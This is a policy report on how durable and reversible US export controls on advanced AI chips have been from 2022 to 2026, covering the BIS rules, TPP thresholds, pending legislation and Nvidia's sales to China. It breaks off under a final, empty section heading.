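# Durability and reversibility of national controls on advanced chip exports

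## What chip export controls cover and what it means to reverse one

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit who may buy the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules. BIS has changed them every year since 2022, mostly to tighten them but occasionally to loosen them.

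How long chip controls last, and how far anyone can undo them, depends a good deal on how companies and countries adjust to them. A chip company may lose a large customer for good, the customer may find a supplier at home, and a third country may build data centers expecting American chips to keep arriving. After a few years, a government that changes its mind may find that canceling the rule does not restore earlier conditions, or that too many businesses now have a reason to resist the change.

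### Why a government can control chips at all

Only a few companies can make AI chips (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market but rely on other companies' factories. Nvidia's H100, for several years the best-known AI chip, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters of silicon and is manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC (NVIDIA, 2022). The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, very fast memory that sits beside the processor. It comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The factories buy their machines from a small number of suppliers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

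The US government can give orders to the American firms on that list, but much of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan and South Korea, on machines that come partly from Europe and Japan. To control that manufacturing, the United States needs either the cooperation of those governments or a legal claim over goods that foreign companies make abroad, and it has used both.

### The main legal terms

The basic instrument is the license requirement, which obliges exporters to get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before a given export. How much trade it stops depends on how BIS treats applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a license unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its facts. BIS's October 2023 revision of the chip rules set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going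 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and a presumption of approval for most other places where it required a license (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS kept the license requirement for China but moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. It expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A change in review policy can therefore turn a near-total ban into managed trade without changing the license requirement or the list of controlled chips.

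The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and the most important for chip controls is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau separately, so they often use the phrase "D:5 or Macau." The rules also take into account who owns the buyer. A Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China counts as a Chinese buyer, so its supplier needs a license. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), traces that requirement to November 2023. BIS (2026) issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that the requirement still held, because so many companies had become unsure.

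The Entity List is BIS's list of named foreign organizations to which exports need a license, and BIS can add to it quickly. On December 2, 2024, BIS announced that it was adding 140 entities, all involved in developing or making advanced chips, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

The foreign direct product rules extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Without them, the controls would not reach a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships straight to a buyer in Asia. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice in the Federal Register (2022) described the rules as the means of deciding whether a foreign-produced item falls under US export regulations. A chip that has never been in the United States can fall under US law if American technology or software went into it in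 a way the rules specify, or if essential equipment in the factory derives from such technology or software. BIS's text of the rules counts testing equipment as a "major component" of a plant if it is essential to production. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so the rules reach very widely.

BIS can combine the two instruments. In *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and attached a foreign direct product rule to the listing. Factories outside the United States then needed a US license to deliver chips made to those companies' designs.

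Until recently, a large gap remained in the controls because Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not import. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### How the rules measure a chip

A control on "advanced" chips needs a definition of advanced. US rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

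TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed listed on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. Longer numbers take more work to multiply, so including the bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, high-precision arithmetic on one scale.

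For the H100, NVIDIA gave a preliminary speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That is 500 MacTOPS, so the TPP is 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, and the TPP is again 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. At 64 bits it performs only 60 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 3,840, but a seller cannot use that figure because the rules take the highest value across all bit lengths. The rules also exclude the doubled speeds that chip companies advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros.

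The main threshold that BIS set in 2023 is a TPP of 4,800. The H100 has more than three times that, and its predecessor, the A100, exceeds it by 4%, at 312 × 16 = 4,992. A second test covers smaller chips, so a company cannot avoid the controls simply by splitting a powerful design into smaller pieces. If a data center chip has a TPP of at least 1,600, BIS also looks at its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of its advanced silicon in square millimeters. The top tier of controls applies at a density of 5.92 or higher. The H100's density is about 20.

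Other provisions also set thresholds in TPP. The case-by-case license review of January 2026 is open to chips below 21,000 TPP that also stay under a limit on memory speed. The H100 needs a license for China and qualifies for this review because it meets both conditions. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 750 H100s, to customers from D:5 countries or Macau.

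### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

Many of the rules below are interim final rules, which take effect without a prior round of public comment and invite comments afterward.

- October 7, 2022: BIS issues the first rule on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
- November 17, 2023: The revised chip rule takes effect, with the TPP threshold of 4,800 and a wider set of countries.
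- December 2, 2024: BIS announces *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also covers high-bandwidth memory.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- January 16, 2025: BIS publishes *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), aimed at chip factories and their customers.
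- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- Spring and summer 2025: The government requires a license for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, then agrees to grant licenses.
- September 30, 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more.
- November 10, 2025: A stay of that ownership rule begins, a formal suspension that leaves the text on the books; the Federal Register (2025) gives its end as November 9, 2026.
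- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.
- January 15, 2026: Case-by-case review begins for the H200 and comparable chips.
- May 31, 2026: BIS confirms that companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau still need licenses wherever they operate.
- November 19, 2026: The remote access rule takes effect, after BIS announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

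### Three meanings of "reversible"

People who call an export control reversible usually mean that a later government could repeal it. Even this legal reversibility is a matter of degree. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not remove most of its text from the regulations until eighteen months later. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule were still in effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

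Commercial reversibility is whether trade goes back to what it was after an export control is lifted. It may not, because a customer who has paid to switch suppliers has little reason to pay again to switch back. Economists call an effect that outlasts its cause "hysteresis."

Material reversibility is whether anyone can recover chips or machines that have already reached the buyer. It matters mostly when a government wants to tighten a control or undo a relaxation it regrets. BIS has acted as though governments usually can't get such goods back. When companies asked for more time to prepare for the October 2022 rule, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese users time to buy key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That argument makes sense only if the government has no good way to recover the equipment later.

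Repealing an export ban can fully restore the old law without restoring most of the trade. Suppose a chip company sells 10,000 chips a year, each as powerful as an H100, to a cloud company abroad. After two years, the chip company's government bans the sales. Three years later, a new government repeals the ban with a one-page notice, which restores the old law in a day. But the cloud company has spent those three years rewriting its software for a domestic chip, and it has signed a long supply contract. It now orders only 2,000 chips a year from its old supplier. The ban also did not affect the 20,000 chips delivered before it, 320 million TPP in all, which kept running in the cloud company's data center throughout.

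If the cloud company had rented those 20,000 chips in the seller's own data center, the seller could have cut off the company's access on the day of the ban. The legal position on repeal would be the same, but the seller could have recovered the computing power.

### Dependence on the trade and dependence on the restriction

Those who depend on the chip trade push against controls, including chip companies with customers in China, foreign buyers with software written for Nvidia's chips, and countries that have promised investors a data center. BIS recorded an early objection in the comments on its October 2022 rule, where a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace those of American firms. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US partners and allies protested the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS gave up enforcing it,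 though the timing alone does not prove that the protests caused that decision.

A restriction also creates beneficiaries who have a reason to keep it. The clearest example is a Chinese chip designer whose domestic customers would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. American buyers of scarce chips may gain too. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. An American cloud company competing for the same chips would lose that priority if the government ended the control outright. The rule also creates a little business for independent laboratories headquartered in the United States, because one of them must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.

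It is harder to say how much political influence these beneficiaries have. Nvidia can lobby Washington openly against a control, and its losses appear in its accounts. A laboratory's testing fees are tiny by comparison, and an American cloud company may also want to sell computing time abroad, which gives it reasons both to support and to oppose the control. The Chinese designer perhaps has the most to lose from repeal. It has no voice in Washington, but it has one in Beijing, where the government can discourage purchases of American chips after the United States has allowed them.

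## How controls are made, suspended and repealed in law

The executive branch makes nearly all US chip controls and can undo most of them on its own. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the President the power to regulate exports and directed that the work go mainly through the Commerce Department, according to a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue anything from a decision on one shipment to a worldwide rule. Broader measures generally take more work to reverse, though less than their scope suggests.

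### Decisions about one company

A license decision is the easiest to undo. BIS reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Its regulations let it revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. A rejected applicant can appeal to a more senior Commerce official. Congress can overturn a single chip license only by passing a law.

BIS can also inform a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. It binds the company on receipt, and BIS does not have to publish it and can cancel it with a second letter. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China, six weeks before the October rule covered the whole industry. In May 2025 it sent letters to the companies that make chip design software. One of them, Synopsys, told investors that its letter arrived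 on May 29 and BIS rescinded it on July 2.

These letters are probably exempt from the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress's main tool for reviewing agency actions. Under the Act, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it through a fast-track procedure. The Act exempts rules of "particular applicability," which GAO reads as rules addressed to an identified entity and tied to its circumstances. A letter to one chip company seems to fit that description. Even where the Act applies, a disapproval needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so it seldom works against a President's own policy.

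Companies can't expect much help from the courts either, whichever instrument BIS uses. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but such cases are hard to win. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel sued after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing.

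### Guidance and promises not to enforce

Guidance is BIS's published view of what its rules mean. BIS can issue or replace it in a day. Guidance cannot create duties that are not in the regulations, but companies tend to follow it because BIS also investigates them.

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also cast doubt on the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement from one section of the regulations to another, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. BIS took a year to resolve the doubt, in guidance dated May 31, 2026.

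That announcement was only a press release. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips* reports that on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS said it would instruct its officials not to enforce the rule and would rescind it in a later notice. An agency can quickly make or withdraw such a promise, and the rule remains law until it is formally rescinded. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a company that ships in reliance on the promise could still be penalized if the agency changes its mind or a new administration reverses the policy. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies as left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

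Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce answered that it had only announced the start of a rulemaking. GAO agreed about the planned rescission, because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to rescind anything. But GAO found that Commerce should have submitted the instruction not to enforce, which counted as a rule because the instruction applied to every exporter and was already final. GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026, when the policy had been in effect for 364 days. The decision gave Congress an argument for reviewing the policy but could not restart enforcement.

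### Stays and published rules

A stay is more formal, because BIS has to publish it in the Federal Register. It is also unusual in that the suspended control returns if nobody acts. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* describes that return as the second phase of the stay that BIS placed on the Affiliates Rule, the ownership rule of September 2025. Four days before the stay was due to end on November 9, 2026, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027.

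As the same notice shows, BIS can move so fast because section 1762 of the 2018 Act exempts it from three steps that ordinary agencies must follow: publishing a proposed rule, taking comments, and usually waiting 30 days after publishing the final text before it takes effect. The exemption applies to both tightening and loosening controls. The executive must tell two congressional committees before changing the regulations, but the committees cannot block the changes. BIS filed the remote access rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it was in force on November 19.

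For chip controls, a final rule is only slightly more settled than an interim final rule, although the difference is larger in most areas of regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no deadline for answering comments on an interim rule. When it extended the stay of the Affiliates Rule, more than a year after issuing that rule, it noted that it had not considered the comments it had received. The January 2026 change for the H200 was a final rule, and BIS made it without first publishing a proposal. BIS can replace either kind of rule with a new one on the same timetable. The main difference is that BIS has stopped asking for comments on a final rule, which gives companies some indication of its intentions but very little information about its powers.

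New rules often include transition periods. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule has a conditional 30-day savings clause, which lets shipments already on their way finish under the old rules. Data centers that already provide Chinese customers with large amounts of computing power have 90 days to get a license.

Delays at BIS usually come from disagreement or indecision inside the government. BIS could lawfully have rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule within days of the press release. Instead, it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations only on February 26, 2026, and withdrew that rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rescission came in November, as part of the remote access rule.

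### A rule written outside BIS

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote access rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy, had directed the work and drafted the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had already reported that a small group within the administration was working on the rule.

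The unusual authorship probably makes no legal difference, because the 2018 Act gives the power to the President, BIS issued the rule under its own name, and companies have almost no way to challenge the drafting in court. It may matter more in practice, because BIS officials must now interpret and make licensing decisions under a text that others wrote. Morrison Foerster found several "contestable" assertions in it about the legal status of data centers built before the rule. Anyone who wants to soften the rule may also have to persuade the Treasury and the White House, which could make it more durable than an ordinary BIS rule. But if those offices change their minds, BIS may not defend it strongly.

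### How long chip controls have lasted

The table below lists the main US chip-related controls since October 2022 and how long each lasted before it was first weakened. A weakening is an act that lifted the control, suspended it, or made licenses much easier to get. A plus sign marks a control that had not been weakened by December 9, 2026, so its number is a minimum. The dates for the H20 come from Nvidia's statements to investors, which give only the month licenses arrived.

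| Control | Instrument | Start | First weakened | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed denial of the most powerful chips for China | Interim final rule | October 7, 2022 | January 15, 2026 | 1,196 |
| License requirement for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere | Interim final rule | November 17, 2023 | Still standing | 1,118+ |
| High-bandwidth memory | Interim final rule | December 2, 2024 | Still standing | 737+ |
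| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | January 15, 2025 | May 13, 2025 | 118 |
| Due diligence by chip factories | Interim final rule | January 16, 2025 | Still standing | 692+ |
| Nvidia H20 | Letter | April 9, 2025 | August 2025 | 114–144 |
| Chip design software (Synopsys) | Letter | May 29, 2025 | July 2, 2025 | 34 |
| Affiliates Rule | Interim final rule | September 29, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | 42 |
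| Remote access rule | Interim final rule | November 19, 2026 | Still standing | 20+ |

The five controls that BIS weakened had lasted about 300 days on average. That average underestimates how long chip controls last in general, because it leaves out three that have already stood for 692 days or more. The share of controls that survive their first five months is a fairer measure. Eight of the nine controls are old enough to count, and four of those survived.

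Four out of eight is weak evidence and should not be used to predict how long the next control will last. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate would run from 16% to 84%. The cases are far from independent, because all four early weakenings happened between May and November 2025, under one administration that was bargaining with China for much of that time. The result also depends on which rules are counted, and the table leaves out Entity List additions, most rules on chipmaking equipment, and the special permissions BIS gave to individual factories.

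Judging by the table, legal form does not seem to decide a control's fate. The Affiliates Rule was a formal rule, yet it lasted only eight days longer than the letter to Synopsys. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule and the due diligence rule for chip factories as interim final rules, a day apart, in the last week of the Biden administration. The new administration abandoned the first within four months but kept the second and tightened it in November 2026. My best guess is that this depended on who objected. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted sales to most of the world, including friendly countries, while the due diligence rule mainly affected factories and those chip designers that BIS had not approved.

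### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

No US chip control since 2022 has rested on a statute written specifically for it, so evidence on whether statutes last longer has to come from elsewhere. The closest precedent is the 1990s control on powerful computers, which also used a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The threshold rose again and again, because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In 1994 the government raised the level at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In January 1996 it sorted countries into tiers. Buyers in a middle tier that included China, Russia and India could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license if they were civilian, and up to 2,000 if they were military. (A single H100 performs more than 8,000 times as many operations per second as that civilian limit, at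 comparable precision.)

Then it emerged that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the defense authorization act it passed in November 1997, which required exporters to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the middle tier. If a government agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but the new level would take effect only 180 days after a report to Congress justifying it.

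The waiting period delayed increases in the thresholds. President Clinton announced a higher notification level in July 1999, but it did not take effect until January 2000. The law still let the executive keep raising the thresholds, and it did. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. In January 2002 President Bush announced a limit of 190,000 MTOPS for the middle tier, 27 times the civilian limit six years earlier.

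The statute lasted, but the restriction it was supposed to protect shrank almost to nothing. Congress had fixed a procedure and left the level of control to the President. It went further with commercial satellites. In 1998 it moved them by law to the stricter list for weapons, and the executive could not move them back until Congress allowed it in 2013. Two cases don't establish much, but they suggest that how long a control lasts depends a good deal on whether the statute sets the control itself or only a procedure.

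### Three bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to chips, which it cannot do now because renting out computing time does not count as an export. The November 2026 rule instead requires a license for the chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because supplying them involves no export of chips. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Commerce has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil under both Biden and Trump. The House passed the Act in January 2026, but it has not become law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending on December 4.

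The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority for scarce chips by requiring companies to show that they had offered their advanced chips to US customers before exporting them to China or another country of concern. The Senate included the Act in its defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text that December. A month later, BIS adopted part of the idea in its conditions for H200 sales, though BIS can remove such a condition in a day. The Act is not among the chip export measures reported in this year's defense bill.

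The AI OVERWATCH Act is the bill closest to passing. The House version of December 2025 treated chips somewhat like weapons by requiring Commerce to notify Congress of planned licenses for China and giving Congress 30 days to block them. Senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate's defense bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Act would now bar sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The H200 would apparently stay under case-by-case review.

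The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. It contains three export bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was likely to pass the controls within days. As of December 9, the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Being part of the defense bill improves the AI OVERWATCH Act's chances of becoming law, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century and a President who dislikes one part has to veto the whole bill.

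### Whether to bind the executive

The best argument for a statute is that in 2025 the executive eased four controls within five months of imposing them. A Chinese cloud company that expects a ban to last a few months can wait it out, and an American chip company can focus on persuading one President. Repealing a statute requires majorities in both chambers and a President willing to sign. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to strip or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill, while Senator Warren warned that corporate profits could override national security. The AI OVERWATCH Act was still in the bill in December.

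One argument against writing chip controls into statute is that the technology changes quickly. A limit that made sense in 1996 no longer made sense by 2002, and a law that names a class of chips could become just as outdated. Mistakes in a statute also take longer to fix. If BIS writes a definition that catches harmless products, it can correct the error in a week, whereas Congress may take years. A statute would also give the President less to offer China in negotiations, because only Congress could lift the ban. That is a drawback only to those who think chip controls should be negotiable in trade talks. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains when they entered the defense bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

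The 18-month term partly addresses the worry about aging. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the minimum period will end around June 2028, when Blackwell will probably be a generation or two behind. The current presidential term ends about seven months later, so the administration that did most of the easing would be under the ban for roughly 18 of its remaining 25 months in office.

A chip ban passed by Congress would bind only as far as the executive enforced it. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that order several times while he sought a buyer. A chip ban would be harder to ignore quietly, since Nvidia would have to ship a banned product openly and report the revenue.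 But the companies that kept carrying TikTok also did so openly, relying on letters from the Attorney General.

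## Chip sellers and the revenue at stake

A company that loses sales to an export control has a reason to want it removed, but lost sales alone don't change a rule. Nvidia first kept its Chinese customers by redesigning its chips to fall just under the limits. When the government restricted a redesigned chip too, Nvidia had to report a large loss on stock it could no longer sell, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the matter to the President. The government reversed its position three months after imposing the restriction.

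In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $17 billion from China, or 13% of its revenue.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed of its connections to other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both, so Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400, left the computing power alone and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in much the same way. Slower connections are a handicap when thousands of chips train a model together, because the chips constantly exchange results, but each chip on its own was about as fast as the original.

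A year later BIS dropped the connection test, and the new thresholds covered both chips. Nvidia responded with the H20. The 2023 rule has a second, lower tier of controls for data center chips, which starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% under the limit. It has the same silicon area as the H100, 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9, also below the threshold. But the rule's thresholds did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters a lot when a trained model is answering users, so the H20 was more useful for that work than one would expect from its TPP.

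Redesigning a chip to meet export limits preserves revenue but makes it less secure. Few customers outside China wanted an H20 when they could buy an H100, so nearly all of the H20's value depended on the US government not changing the limit the chip was designed to meet.

### The H20 decisions of 2025

On April 9, 2025, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, neither of which the 2023 thresholds had included.

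Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It told investors that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and parts it had committed to buy. Companies must write down stock when they no longer expect to recover its cost, and a chip made for China is worth little if it can't be sold there. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia recovered a small part of the loss by selling some of the H20s outside China, which added $180 million to its results for the following quarter.

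The $4.5 billion charge probably helped Nvidia's case in Washington, because it gave the damage a specific amount and date. Companies that oppose a control usually have to rely on forecasts of future sales, which officials can dispute. Nvidia could also trace its loss to a single letter, which BIS could easily cancel.

Huang met President Trump in July 2025, and on July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20. The timing suggests that lobbying helped, but it's unclear how much, because the United States was also negotiating a trade truce with China and the Commerce Secretary linked the H20 decision to those talks.

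In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

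Few of the sales took place. A second Fortune (2025) article reported that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July, though Kress thought it might sell up to $5 billion worth the next quarter. H20 sales that quarter came to about $50 million, according to VectorShift, a site that summarizes earnings calls. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. At 15%, the government's share of $50 million would have been $7.5 million.

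### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025, Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. This was a much bigger concession than the one he had made with the H20. The H200 is a standard product that American companies also buy. It matches the H100's computing speed, has more and faster memory, and has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

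This time BIS fitted the limit to existing chips. The January 2026 rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, is just under the ceiling of 21,000.

BIS measures the 50% volume cap on these sales in TPP and applies it to each product's cumulative US shipments, from the first commercial shipments to the date of the license application. If Nvidia had shipped 1.5 million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 750,000 to China and Macau. American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips, so the H200's cap can now rise only slowly.

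The promise not to delay American orders covers all of the seller's advanced chips, including models it isn't selling to China. The seller must also certify that its exports will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. ABC News reports that high-bandwidth memory is in short supply, but the capacity condition does not mention memory, so a shortage would matter under the rule only if it delayed an American order.

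The customer checks cover people who use the chips over a network as well as the company that buys them. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, or who belong to companies from those places. A buyer that rents out computing time may not pass on models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

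Most of the information BIS has comes from the seller, which gets some of it from the Chinese buyer. BIS can fairly easily check how many chips Nvidia ships to American customers, but it will have a much harder time checking who logs in to a data center in China. Easing the rule gave BIS no new power to inspect data centers there.

### How much Nvidia sold

BIS approved far more chips than Chinese buyers received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that a House committee released in November. They list licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped." *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each Chinese company could apparently buy up to 100,000 H200s under its US license.

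Nvidia's H200 deliveries to China remained negligible in July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips arrived in August, when Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending October 25. In November it announced it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology, had not approved large-scale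 imports.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s. If the Hong Kong count is right, Nvidia cannot have recorded most of those chips as sales in that quarter.

The table compares the sales to China with Nvidia's total revenue for the quarters when Nvidia reported both. The China figures cover H20s in 2025 and licensed Hopper chips in 2026.

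| Quarter ended | Total revenue | Sales of these chips to China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion | 10.4% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | None | 0% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $0.05 billion | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.1% |

Kress, interim chief executive when she announced the halt, did not give a reason for it or say whether it was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, amid questions about chip smuggling and his private life, and the company reinstated him later that month. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace." Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Selling to China had become a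 political risk for the company even with a license. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows that senators from both parties questioned Huang in December about smuggled chips.

### A government that takes a share

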